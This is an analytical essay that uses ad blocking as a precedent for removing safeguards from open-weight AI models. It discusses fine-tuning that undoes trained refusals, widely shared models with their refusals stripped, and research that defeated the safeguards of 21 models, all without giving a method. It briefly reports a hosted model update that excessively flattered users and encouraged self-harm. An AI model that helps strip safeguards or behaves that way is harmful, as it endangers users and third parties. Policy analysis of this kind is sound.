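# Ad Blocking as a Precedent for Removing Safeguards from Open-Weight AI Models

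## What do ad blocking and removing a model's safeguards have in common?

Ad blocking is the use of software to keep advertisements off a web page. The software runs on the reader's own device or network and does not need the website's consent. The first ad blocker appeared in 1996 as an add-on to the Netscape browser. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) recounts how ad blockers had grown by the 2010s from a niche tool for technically adept users into one of the most widespread user-side tools on the web. Publishers saw them as a direct threat because advertising was the main source of income for news sites, whose revenues were already in crisis.

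An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Developers usually give such a model safeguards, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. But anyone with a copy can change the model, and some people remove the refusals.

In both cases, a provider sends something to a machine that someone else owns, and the owner decides what the machine does with it. A website can send a browser instructions to display an ad, but it cannot make the browser follow them. A developer can train a model to refuse requests, but it cannot stop someone who has the model file from training it further. Publishers have fought ad blocking for two decades, and the dispute has produced software, field experiments and court judgments. The argument over open-weight models is only a few years old. How well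 the older dispute applies to the newer one depends a good deal on how browsers and models work, so it helps to explain that first.

### How a page reaches the screen

When a reader clicks on a link to a news article, the browser sends a request to the publisher's server, which sends back an HTML file. The file contains the article's text, tags that mark its headings and paragraphs, and the addresses of other files the page needs, such as images, style sheets and scripts.

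web.dev's *Understand the critical path*, a Google guide for people who build websites, sets out what happens next. From the HTML the browser builds an internal tree of the page's parts, the Document Object Model or DOM. It builds a second structure from the style sheets, which govern appearance, and scripts may then alter either one. The browser combines the two, works out where each part fits on the page, and paints the pixels. It starts on the first piece of HTML to arrive without waiting for the rest, and it repeats parts of the process as further files come in. All of this takes place on the reader's machine.

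Most advertisements load as separate files. The HTML contains an address on an advertising company's server, and the browser has to request the ad from that server. In request blocking, the ad blocker compares each outgoing request with its rules and cancels the ones that match, so the ad never arrives. *How to write filters*, the manual for Adblock Plus, one of the best-known ad blockers, shows how much a rule's wording matters. A rule that gives the exact address of one banner fails as soon as the site renumbers its banners, so rule writers use wildcards or block everything in the site's advertising folder. But broad rules can block too much. A rule against "adv" also blocks a page called "advice", and somebody then has to write an exception. Some pages break when an expected script fails to arrive, and for those the ad blocker can supply an empty file of the right type.

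Other ads arrive inside the HTML with the article, so there is no separate request to cancel. Ad blockers handle these with element hiding, in which a rule identifies the ad's place in the internal tree, for example by its label, and tells the browser not to display it. The ad still arrives and stays in the tree, where, as Adblock Plus points out, the page's own scripts can find it. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) reports that browsers nearly always still fetch whatever a hidden element requests, so hiding saves the reader no data and adds no privacy. Blocking and hiding look much the same on screen, but only blocking changes the traffic that servers see, by removing a request.

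### A few volunteers and millions of readers

Hardly any readers write these rules themselves. They rely on filter lists, shared sets of rules that an ad blocker downloads and keeps up to date. The most popular is EasyList, which Rick Petnel started in 2005. In a later update of their paper, Snyder and colleagues counted 71,217 rules in it as of February 2019. About 47 per cent blocked requests, 44 per cent hid elements, and about 9 per cent were exceptions. The proportions seem to have stayed similar. According to Chrome for Developers' *Content filtering*, Google's guidance for makers of browser extensions, EasyList has about 35,000 rules for requests, and more than 40 per cent of the whole list hides elements.

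Very few people do most of this work. When Snyder and colleagues studied EasyList's history, its forum had more than 6,000 registered members, but the five most active contributors had made about 77 per cent of the recorded changes. Half of all changes came within 1.12 hours of the previous one. EasyList currently names four authors, and a forum community helps them. Their list reaches millions of people through blockers such as Raymond Hill's *uBlock Origin*, which turns it on by default and had 10,869,832 users on Firefox alone in late August 2026.

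This arrangement also spreads errors. Digiday's *'Just four dudes'* reports that EasyList hid dealers' listings on the car marketplace Autotrader UK from some visitors with ad blockers. Fixing the problem on its own side would have meant changing hundreds of thousands of pages, so Autotrader pleaded for an exception on the list's message board. The matter took nearly a week to settle. Anyone who dislikes such a decision can copy the list and run a separate version, as Gamba and colleagues note, but commercial sites have no say in what the original list blocks.

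Publishers were up against more than individual readers, because one skilled person could write a blocking rule that people without the skill could use. Something similar has happened with AI models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method to stop them refusing, up from about 600 in 2024. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) put the number of models on the site explicitly tuned to lack safeguards at roughly 7,000. These counts of uploads give little idea of how many people use the models, but they do show that a user who wants a model without refusals doesn't need to know how to make one.

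Filter lists need ongoing updates because websites change and old rules stop matching. An altered model doesn't need this upkeep, since its weights stay the same and its behavior won't change. However, it falls behind in ability as newer models come out, and someone has to repeat the alteration for each new release.

### Weights, refusals and filters

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A large language model has billions of them. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to do a long series of calculations on them, generating the reply a small piece of text at a time.

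A developer sets a model's weights in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection and gains most of its knowledge. At this point it will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. In a later stage, the developer trains it on examples of helpful replies to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. Often the developer also has people or other models score its replies, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each adjustment is tiny, but after enough of them the model becomes likely to refuse harmful requests.

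So a trained refusal is a tendency held in the same numbers as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate component. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, changes those numbers again. Many people do it for good reasons, and Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. But further training can undo what earlier training did, and unlike ad blocking, it can do so by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe before.

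Many services run filters alongside the model. These are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's request before the main model receives it or check the reply before the user sees it. They can work very well on the developer's own servers. A developer can also publish a filter with a model's weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial for users to disable.

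The two kinds of safeguard correspond loosely to the two kinds of advertisement. A filter beside the model resembles an ad from another server, because it is a separate piece that the owner of the machine can leave out. A trained refusal is closer to an ad inside the HTML, which arrives mixed in with what the user wanted. However, removing the refusal differs from hiding the ad. Element hiding leaves the page itself unchanged, and the reader can see the ad again by switching off the blocker. Changing the weights alters the model itself, and may affect things about it that the user never meant to touch.

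### Hosted and local models

Many people only use AI models over the internet, sending requests to a model that runs on the provider's machines. This gives the provider server-side control, so it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released for download. People were downloading it from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have reversed the release.

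A local model's weights are stored on the user's own computer, and the model can run without an internet connection, so the developer sees neither requests nor replies. This attracts many users because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, they never have to send sensitive data to anyone else's server. But the developer also cannot notice misuse or be sure that users will install a corrected version. A host such as Hugging Face can take a model off its site, but copies remain on private disks, and people can upload them elsewhere.

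In a common middle case, a user downloads open weights and runs them on a rented computer in a data centre. The company that rents out the computer then has server-side control, but the model's developer does not.

### Three meanings of "enforce"

People who ask whether a developer can enforce a safeguard may mean any of three things, and the ad-blocking dispute includes examples of each.

Publishers and AI developers can both try to make their ads or safeguards technically hard to remove. A publisher can disguise its ads so that filter rules miss them. A developer can try to train refusals that survive later changes to the weights, a property researchers call tamper resistance. Developers have made little progress on this so far. Researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears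 open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

Or they may mean making removal unlawful, through a statute, a court ruling or a licence that forbids certain uses or changes. A legal ban doesn't change the file, so it works only where someone can find out who broke the rule and has a reason to pursue them. Publishers have also tried to make ad blocking unlawful, but Gamba and colleagues report that German courts ruled it lawful.

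The remaining possibility is to make removal harder or less convenient, while leaving it possible and perhaps legal. Forbes did this by withholding its articles from readers until they allowed ads. For models, the nearest equivalent may be delisting by hosting sites. Bengio and colleagues judge that delisting a model puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy.

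In practice, the technical meaning tends to turn into the one about effort. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at best make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". A few weeks of expert work would deter nearly everyone if each user had to do it alone, but once one expert uploads the result, everyone else only has to download it. A defence that relies on effort therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share the result, unless hosts or the law can make sharing difficult.

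### Where the precedent may not carry over

The clearest difference between the two cases is timing. A browser fetches a page anew at each visit, so the publisher can send something different each time: a disguised advertisement, a script that looks for ad blockers, a demand for payment, or nothing at all. Blockers can adapt to each change, but the publisher can always make another. A developer releases a model's weights only once. As Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." The developer can't respond until it releases its next model, and even then users can keep the old one. Evidence that publishers withstood ad blocking through server-side control would therefore have little bearing on open weights, but evidence that they lost despite that control would be worrying for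 developers, who start with less.

The other difference is who gets hurt. Blocking an advertisement mainly costs the publisher money, but many safeguards protect people who are neither the developer nor the user. Casper gives the example of offenders who generate images of child sexual abuse, and who favour openly available models because these run offline, with few opportunities to moderate the content. Other safeguards protect the user, as when a model declines to encourage self-harm, and some mostly spare the developer embarrassment.

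The difference affects what would count as success. A publisher can tolerate ad blocking if enough readers still see the advertisements, because its losses are roughly proportional to the number of people who block them. The harm from altered models need not be proportional to the number of people who alter them. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and they worry about the highly motivated few. A measure that kept 95 per cent of people from blocking advertisements would be a success for a publisher, but a safeguard against helping with a biological weapon could stop the same share of people and still fail, depending on who was in the other 5 per cent.

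## What happened when Forbes told readers to turn off their ad blockers?

On 17 December 2015, the American business magazine Forbes began withholding articles from some website visitors who used ad blockers. A script checked each visitor's browser, and visitors whose ad blockers it detected saw the message "Please turn off your ad blocker in order to continue" in place of the article. This kind of barrier is known in the trade as a wall. Until then, most publishers had either ignored ad blockers or politely asked readers to turn them off. Digiday's *Forbes starts blocking ad-block users* gives The Atlantic as an example of a magazine that asked but left the choice to the reader.

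In return Forbes promised an "ad-light experience" for 30 days. When Digiday tried it, the top story still carried a banner, three large display ads and eight paid links to other sites, though nothing moved or played video. Forbes also dropped the full-screen ads it usually put in front of the site and between articles. Digiday thought this created an awkward incentive, since people who had installed an ad blocker now got a better site than people who hadn't.

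The test was also rather buggy. Talking Biz News' *How Forbes.com has overcome ad blocking software* quotes Lewis DVorkin, Forbes's chief product officer, admitting that some readers turned off their blockers and still couldn't get in, while others got in with their blockers running. Some contributors on corporate networks that blocked ads could no longer check their own published articles. Contributors who wrote about video games were the most worried, because gamers had taken up ad blocking early.

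### How many readers complied

Forbes estimated that about 13 per cent of its 43 million monthly US visitors used ad blockers, according to MediaPost's *Turn Off Your Blockers (Or Maybe You Shouldn't)*. That is roughly 5.6 million people. According to DVorkin, quoted in Nieman Lab (2016), about 2.1 million visitors had seen the message by 3 January, and 903,000 of them (42.4 per cent) had turned off their blockers. Forbes showed those readers 15 million ads that they would otherwise have blocked.

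The share of readers who turned off their ad blockers held up as the test grew. In February DVorkin put it at 42.3 per cent, or 4 million people, according to Roush (2016), *Ad blocking experiment hasn’t affected Forbes readership*. Digiday's *Forbes sales chief* later reported 44 per cent, or 8 million. Other publishers had broadly similar results. Fortune's *Blocking ad blockers* (2015) reports that about two-thirds of readers complied when the German publisher Axel Springer put up a wall at its newspaper Bild, although very few bought the subscription it offered as an alternative. At Incisive Media, a British business publisher, ad blocking fell by 40 per cent, according to Digiday's *Incisive Media sees 40 percent drop in ad blocking after banning access*.

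Forbes published much less about the 58 per cent who didn't comply. Some may not have known how. In March 2016 Forbes surveyed a small share of its ad-block users. Nearly 70 per cent of those who answered a question about exempting a single site from their blocker said they didn't know how, according to MediaPost's *Forbes Had A Few Surprises At SXSW* (2016). Others presumably left. In a survey Nieman Lab (2016) covered that July, 28 per cent of people said a forced choice would make them more likely to stop visiting a site entirely.

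DVorkin responded to such worries by citing record traffic of 76 million visitors in January. But most of those visitors never saw the wall, so the total could have risen even if every reader who refused had left for good. He also reported that people who turned off their blockers spent an average of 149 seconds per session reading, against 117 seconds for a control group who kept theirs on and 92 seconds for readers without blockers. Readers willing to change their settings for an article were probably keener than average already, so these numbers don't show that the wall made anyone read for longer.

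Forbes later ran a much better test, which Zhao, Kalra and colleagues (2020) describe in *To be Tough or Soft*. The 2018 experiment randomly divided 40,000 ad-block users on the Forbes site into two equal groups. For the first month, both groups saw "acceptable ads", less intrusive ones that ad-blocking companies agree to let through. Then one group met a wall, while the other kept seeing acceptable ads. The researchers compared how each group's behaviour changed and attributed the difference between the two changes to the wall.

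The wall reduced page views per session by 19.3 per cent and time per session by 23.0 per cent. Casual readers, who made up 86 per cent of the sample, accounted for much of the loss in page views, because many of them refused to turn off their ad blockers and left. Zhao and colleagues found no statistically significant effect among the most engaged readers, and they conclude that loyal readers will view the pages whatever the publisher does. That may well be right, but this group was only 1.36 per cent of the sample, or about 540 people, and the margin of error was wide enough that their page views could have fallen by a quarter.

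The compliance rate was a poor measure of how well the wall worked. Between the first 20 days and the next 20, the share of sessions in which readers let the ads through rose from 48.3 to 65.5 per cent, but the average number of visits per reader fell from 1.96 to 1.33. Multiplying these gives the number of visits with ads switched on, which fell slightly, from about 0.95 per reader to 0.87. Some of that decline would have happened without a wall, since casual readers stop visiting anyway, but the rate rose largely because the people who refused had stopped coming back. *A field study on the impact of the counter ad-blocking wall strategy*, which reports a randomised experiment at a large global publisher, likewise attributes most of the lost engagement to readers who refuse and leave.

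A publisher loses no advertising income when a reader who blocks every ad leaves, but it does lose income if that reader would have tolerated acceptable ads. Zhao and colleagues advise against an ad-block wall unless a site has many loyal readers.

An ad may be worth less when the person seeing it has been trying to avoid ads. De Haan (2024), in *The drivers and consequences of ad blocking*, studied this with an experiment and then an extensive survey. He compared how people with and without ad blockers responded to banner ads. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, *Ad Blockers Are an Opportunity, Not a Threat*, the ad-block users spent 10 to 20 per cent less time on the page, thought less of the website and paid less attention to the banners. The ads were 190 per cent more effective on the people without blockers.

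The 10 to 20 per cent difference in time on a site may partly reflect how ad-block users behave on any page, though people sometimes cite it as the effect of forced ads. It comes from comparing ad-block users with other users, and nobody assigned people to the two groups at random. It also seems to contradict DVorkin's finding that former blockers read for longer than everyone else, probably because DVorkin counted only the ad-block users who had agreed to turn off their blockers.

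Turning off an ad blocker for a while may have some lasting effect. Lin et al. (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which they asked some ad-block users to uninstall their blockers and some non-users to install one. Both requests changed what people did after the experiment ended, but people who had tried an ad blocker for the first time were more likely to stick with the change. A publisher that persuades a reader to turn off their blocker for 30 days therefore can't count on the reader leaving it off.

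### The malware story

Most people who remember the Forbes wall remember it for a report of malware. On 4 January 2016 Brian Baskin, a digital forensics specialist, wrote on Twitter that Forbes had held back an article until he disabled his ad blocker, and that he "was immediately given pop-under malware". A pop-under is a window that opens behind the reader's current window, and malware is software meant to harm the person who runs it.

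The story spread quickly. By the next day, another Twitter user was telling Forbes that a professional forensics examiner had documented malware on its site. Dzombak (2016) mentioned the malware in the headline of a blog post, *Ad light malware heavy*, the day after Forbes published its first results. Engadget's *You say advertising, I say block that malware* (2016) then described one man's pop-up as an attack on visitors in general. It said that security researchers had gone to the magazine's "30 Under 30" list to see a colleague honoured, turned off their blockers as instructed, and received malware that would probably steal their passwords or lock up their hard drives for ransom. Baskin had been looking for advice on armour in the video game *Fallout 4*, not reading the list.

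In March 2016 Baskin explained on his blog, Ghetto Forensics, what had happened. After he disabled his blocker, a pop-under offered him a file called setup.exe, which he downloaded and examined. It was an installer for a version of Oracle's widely used Java software that was more than a year old. He calculated the file's hash, a short string that identifies its contents, and it matched that of Oracle's genuine installer. He had called the file malware because Twitter left him little room. Within seconds he had posted follow-ups explaining that it was actually "crapware", or unwanted junk, but hardly anyone shared them.

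Nobody found out where the pop-up came from. The page in Baskin's browser cache listed forbes.com as the referring site, but Forbes's records of its advertising system indicated that no such page should exist. Baskin found no trace of a rogue program on his computer. He browsed for two weeks with all ad blocking off and never saw the pop-up again. He concluded that the advertisement "was not malware" and left Forbes on the list of sites where his blocker stays off.

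The correction established that the file was an old copy of Java, but not why a page was offering it to someone who hadn't asked for it. Baskin wondered whether the page had offered something else at other times, or whether somebody wanted people to have the outdated version. One reader of Ghetto Forensics objected that old Java is vulnerable and that an unsolicited offer of it is hardly reassuring. Baskin replied that there were "levels of grey", and that this was a few levels below malware.

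By then the correction was unlikely to reach most people who had seen the claim. Baskin counted 6,693 shares of the Engadget article and dozens of other articles based on it, and he says that Engadget never contacted him. On 23 February the security expert Bruce Schneier repeated the claim in a blog post, *The Ads vs. Ad Blockers Arms Race* (2016). Baskin commented about an hour later that the pop-up wasn't malware, but the claim is still in the post. In December 2026, Wikipedia's article on ad blocking also listed the Forbes pop-up among notable malware incidents.

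### Malicious ads that were real

The general worry behind the story was sound. Large publishers rarely choose ads individually. They sell space through automated auctions, often via several intermediaries, so an attacker can buy an ad and reach a respectable site's readers without dealing with the site. In his own post, Baskin mentions attacks through ads at the New York Times and the BBC, and says that Forbes had suffered a real one in 2015. He complained that people had grouped his pop-up with these attacks.

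Several governments' security agencies, including the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, now recommend blocking ads for this reason. The FBI recommends it as protection against online scams. Forbes was asking readers to turn off software that these agencies now advise people to use, and it could not fully vouch for the ads readers would then receive.

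The evidence became much stronger in October 2026, when Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) presented the first technical demonstration that attackers had used targeted ads to infect devices with "zero-click" spyware, which needs no action from the victim. Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group, concluded with high confidence that devices at the Al Jazeera media network were infected with spyware from the Israeli company Candiru. Another Israeli firm, Discover-Tech, posed as an ordinary advertising business and bid for space in the same auctions as other advertisers. When one of its ads appeared on a target's device, code in the ad could start the infection.

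Discover-Tech had been on Google's list of approved vendors since 2020, and in four months it bid on 3.77 billion chances to show an ad, according to *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026). *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the scheme was hard for the companies that served and displayed the firm's ads to spot because the firm avoided passing malicious code to them. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) gives 45 as the number of devices targeted, with no count of how many the spyware infected, so Smalley goes too far in writing that the firm infected devices belonging to at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists.

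Request blocking would have kept such an ad off a device if a rule matched it, but element hiding might not have stopped the ad's code from running. Browser ad blockers also don't affect ads inside mobile apps, where Discover-Tech bought space too.

So readers had a good reason to block Forbes's ads, beyond finding them tiresome. That reason doesn't fully apply to AI models, because what people remove from a model is usually a safeguard.

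### What Forbes could still withhold

Roughly two in five readers turned off their ad blockers because Forbes withheld the article they wanted until they did. Those who refused couldn't read it on Forbes. The magazine could also check for a blocker at every visit and ask again, so it didn't have to rely on readers' promises. Digiday's *Forbes* reports that it planned to cut off readers who had complied and then switched their blockers back on, allowing them one page on a later visit.

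Forbes could withhold its next article from readers who kept their ad blockers on, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model already has all of it and loses nothing by ignoring a request to leave the refusals in place.

The developer still controls its future versions and hosted services. It could offer its next model only through its own servers, or close the accounts of customers it catches distributing altered copies. These measures are less targeted than the Forbes wall, which was meant to turn away only people with ad blockers. Withholding the next model from download sites would affect everyone who wants to download it, including the many users who never altered a safeguard.

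The threat also depends on users having no good substitute. One commenter on Schneier's post said a site, Forbes as far as he could remember, had blocked him for using an ad blocker when he was looking for a story about Bill Gates. He searched for the same news and found it at ten other sites. If one developer shuts a user out, the user can turn to another developer's open weights. Withholding future versions might sway a company that has built its products around one developer's models and needs the upgrades, just as Forbes seems to have lost few of its most loyal readers to its ad-blocker wall. Withholding them would do little to deter someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a model they already have.

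AI developers can more easily copy the "ad-light" half of the bargain. When Forbes asked people why they blocked ads, the most common answer, from 36 per cent, was that ads were too annoying, and the magazine later dropped the autoplay videos at the top of its articles. Developers can similarly train a model to refuse fewer harmless requests before releasing it, so that fewer people look for an altered copy out of irritation. That would not help with users who want the harmful answers.

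## Could publishers stop ad blocking by technical means?

The Forbes wall used a script to detect which readers had an ad blocker. After meeting a similar wall at Wired in February 2016, Schneier wrote that he hoped and expected ad blockers would come to evade such scripts, and they mostly did. Publishers have had more success when they moved the decision off the reader's page, either to their own servers or into software that the reader can't easily change.

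### Detecting a blocker, and hiding one

Browsers don't normally give a web page a list of the reader's extensions, so a detection script usually uses bait. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) describes the two common kinds. A site can request a file that ad blockers will block because of its name, such as "ads.js", and check whether it arrived. Or it can add an empty box labelled as an ad and measure the box's height, which will be zero if a blocker has hidden it.

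Estimates of how many sites detected ad blockers varied with the method. Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues (2016), in *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking*, found detection scripts from 12 suppliers on at least 6.7 per cent of the 5,000 most popular websites. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, put the share at 30.5 per cent of the top 10,000. They loaded each site with and without an ad blocker and compared which parts of its code ran, so they also caught sites that detected blockers without telling the reader. When they checked 1,000 of the detecting sites by hand, 934 showed no visible reaction. If those 1,000 were typical, only about 2 per cent of the top 10,000 reacted visibly. Many of the others were collecting statistics. Publishers could detect far more ad blocking than they chose to confront, perhaps because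 they feared that readers who met a wall would leave, as Forbes later found.

The volunteers who write filter lists could counter a detector by blocking its script or by writing an exception that let the bait through. EasyList wrote an exception for the news site Numerama, so the bait file loaded and the script did not detect the ad blocker. Iqbal and colleagues used archived copies of the top 5,000 sites to see how quickly such rules appeared. Rules from the EasyList project covered 82 per cent of detectors within 100 days, against 32 per cent for a separate list called Anti-Adblock Killer. But EasyList's figure probably describes far fewer sites, since its rules matched only 0.4 per cent of the 5,000, while Anti-Adblock Killer's matched 8.7 per cent. Publishers could often expect a new detector to work for weeks or months.

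Publishers could hold off ad blockers for longer by writing their own detectors. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) examined 50 sites that detected blockers and found 40 different implementations. Forbes served its detector in the same file as the rest of the site's scripts, so a blocker couldn't block the detector without also blocking those scripts.

Researchers therefore tried deceiving the detectors instead of blocking them. Storey and colleagues built a prototype that left the ads on the page but covered them, and changed the information the browser gave the page's scripts so that the ads seemed visible. None of the 50 sites detected it. Zhu and colleagues rewrote detection scripts on their way to the browser so that they always ran as if the reader had no blocker. This removed the visible reaction to ad blocking on 352 of 428 sites and broke only one.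 *ShadowBlock: A Lightweight and Stealthy Adblocking Browser* describes a browser with the deception built in. It got past all 201 anti-blocker notices in its test, while filter lists got past 59.

These success rates probably overstate the prototypes' effectiveness, because the people who wrote the detectors had never seen the prototypes and so couldn't respond to them. Even if they had, their options would have been limited.

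### Disguising the ads

A publisher can also make its ads harder for blockers to recognise. The simplest way is to keep changing the addresses the ads come from. *WebGraph* (2021) cites a 2018 report of an ad network that used an algorithm to generate new domain names faster than filter lists could add them. The network also ran cryptocurrency-mining code in visitors' browsers.

In August 2016 Facebook went further and changed its pages so that the code enclosing a newsfeed ad looked the same as the code enclosing a friend's post. Any remaining differences were in more deeply nested code, which the filter rules of the time couldn't check. Adblock Plus found a flaw in the disguise within days, and Facebook fixed it. When Storey and colleagues wrote their paper the following year, Adblock Plus still couldn't block newsfeed ads. They report that the change contributed to 22 per cent growth in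 Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, worth roughly $1 billion a year. But Facebook's advantage didn't last. A 2017 Ad Age article, also cited in *WebGraph*, reported that one ad blocker's "successful assault" on Facebook was entering its second month.

Facebook was the only large publisher Zhu and colleagues knew of that had tried this. It runs its own advertising system, so it has more control than most publishers over how it delivers its ads.

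US and EU rules require that people be able to tell an ad is an ad, so a blocker can still detect ads that are perfectly disguised in the code. Storey and colleagues built a blocker that ignored the code and looked for what a reader would see, such as the word "Sponsored" or the AdChoices icon, a small mark that the industry puts on targeted ads. In one test, it identified all 50 Facebook ads. In another, on 100 news sites, it found 208 of 212 ads with the icon and raised three false alarms.

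The method relies on advertisers labelling their ads, and 37 of the 173 ads in a separate sample from news sites had no label. Publishers could also distort the labels so that only people could read them, although blind people who use screen readers might then be unable to read them. Storey and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested their method against publishers determined to defeat it. Researchers have since worked on evading blockers that learn to recognise ads, so detecting ads by their appearance hasn't settled the contest between publishers and ad blockers either.

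### Why the reader usually has the last move

Storey and colleagues reduce the contest between publishers and ad blockers to four situations: the reader sees the ads; a blocker hides them unnoticed; the site detects the blocker and nags the reader or shuts them out; or the blocker disables the detector as well. They found no situation in which the publisher disables the blocker, because of how browsers work. A script on a page has to query the browser to find out what is on the page, and an extension, which has more power than the script, can change the result. The publisher can make its script harder to recognise, but the script can't reach outside the page to switch off the extension.

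Using this advantage takes work. EasyList's maintainers made about 660 changes a month in 2015 to keep up. To hide from the server as well, a blocker has to download the ad and cover it up, so the reader loses the benefits of blocking the request.

The argument assumes that readers fully control their browsers. Storey and colleagues knew that browser makers who earn their money from advertising might not cooperate, and they bet that at least some others would. The argument also applies only to what has already reached the reader's device. One commenter on Schneier's post got past the wall at Wired by copying the page's text into a document. This worked because Wired had sent the whole article and then covered it up. If Wired had kept the article on its server, the commenter could not have copied it.

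### How YouTube withholds the video

YouTube sends a video in pieces as the viewer watches, so it can withhold the rest. In 2023 it began warning people with ad blockers that they were breaking its terms, and that the player might stop after three videos unless they allowed ads or paid for a Premium subscription. In November 2026 the Swedish site Adblock (2026) reported that YouTube's help page still warns that playback will be blocked for people who keep blocking ads. In Sweden, viewers who would rather pay can get Premium Lite, the cheaper subscription, for 99 kronor a month.

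The warnings depend on detecting ad blockers, which blockers can try to prevent, as they did elsewhere. In June 2024 YouTube began testing server-side ad insertion, which doesn't depend on detection. YouTube joins the ad to the video before sending it, rather than leaving the video player to fetch the ad separately. Both arrive as one stream from the same address, so blocking that address would block the video too.

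A blocker might still detect when the ad is playing, since the player needs that information to label the ad and offer a skip button. It could then mute the sound and blank the screen. But it can't play the next part of the video before the server sends it. If YouTube holds that part back for the length of a 30-second ad, the viewer waits 30 seconds whether or not they see the ad.

Even so, people still block ads on YouTube. On 8 July 2026 DuckDuckGo, best known for its private search engine, announced that its browser would block them by default on iOS, Windows and Mac. Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026) reports that the feature uses uBlock Origin's filter lists and removes ads before and during videos. DuckDuckGo probably would not have launched it if server-side insertion had made those lists useless. Either YouTube still sends many ads separately or blockers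 have found ways to handle the inserted ones.

### Apps in place of websites

Hawkins (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo Will Now Block YouTube Ads By Default* that DuckDuckGo's feature works only in its own browser. It doesn't block ads in the YouTube app, because YouTube writes the app that displays the video, and phones keep apps separate so that a browser extension can't interfere with them.

People can still filter ads across a whole phone or home network with software that blocks connections to known advertising servers. This works on many apps that get their ads from outside companies. It fails when the ads come from the same servers as the content, because blocking those servers would also block the content.

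Users can also install an altered copy of the app. YouTube Vanced, once the best-known version without ads, shut down in 2022 after a legal threat from YouTube's owner, Google. Others have since replaced it. Apps therefore make ad blocking harder for most people, but not impossible. A user who alters an app still depends on YouTube's servers for the videos.

### Chrome's new rules for extensions

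Google also makes Chrome, the most popular browser, so it can limit what ad blockers do there. In 2018 it announced Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for Chrome extensions. Previously, an extension could inspect and cancel each request as the browser made it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome checks requests against them. Google said this would make browsing faster and protect people from malicious extensions, some of which had stolen data. Critics suspected that Google, which makes most of its money from ads, wanted to weaken ad blockers.

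The change also limited how many rules a blocker could use. Chrome allows each extension 30,000 built-in rules and can allow more, but EasyList has over 30,000 for requests alone. Google raised its original limits after talking to the makers of ad blockers.

*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, tested whether ad blockers had become worse by running the old and new versions of four popular ones on 114 websites, repeating the measurements ten times. The average number of ads blocked per site differed by only 0.04, which was not statistically significant, and the new versions blocked trackers just as well. The new versions left visible gaps on the page slightly more often. In 14 of 100 side-by-side comparisons, only the new version left a gap, while in two, only the old version did.

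Gamba and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that the change substantially reduced what ad blockers could do, though they add that developers disagree about how much it matters in practice. The Frankfurt results don't rule this out. The researchers tested ordinary display ads with the blockers' default settings, and left out video ads. They showed that blockers could still do their routine work, but not that blockers could respond as quickly as before to a site that keeps changing its methods, as YouTube does. The lost flexibility would matter most on such a site.

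Google planned to finish retiring the old version by June 2025. Firefox has kept the old way of blocking requests, and Brave builds filter lists into the browser. People who want more blocking than Chrome allows can still get it, but as Gamba and colleagues observe, they now have to switch browsers. Google brought this about without banning any ad blockers, and no ordinary publisher could have done the same.

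### A device that vouches for its software

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which could have removed readers' last way around publishers' technical measures against ad blocking. A website could request proof of the software and device a browser was running on. The browser would pass the request to an "attester", such as the maker of the operating system, which would check the device and sign a statement about it with a secret key. The website's server would verify the signature and use the statement to determine what to send. An extension can change the information a page's script receives from the browser, but it can't forge a signature without the key.

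The engineers presented the idea as a defence against bots, fake ad views and cheating in online games. They wrote that they did not aim to interfere with extensions, and that browsers should still work without the proof. They also considered withholding the proof at random in a small share of visits, to discourage websites from turning away everyone who lacked it.

This didn't reassure critics. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, as did the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They feared that websites would accept only browsers and operating systems approved by a few large companies. If a site could demand proof of what software a reader was using, it could eventually turn away software that blocked its ads, even if the engineers didn't intend this.

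In November 2023 Google announced that, after hearing the feedback, its Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google turned instead to a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps. Public opposition seems to have stopped the original proposal, rather than any technical obstacle, since Android apps could already have Google verify the device they were running on.

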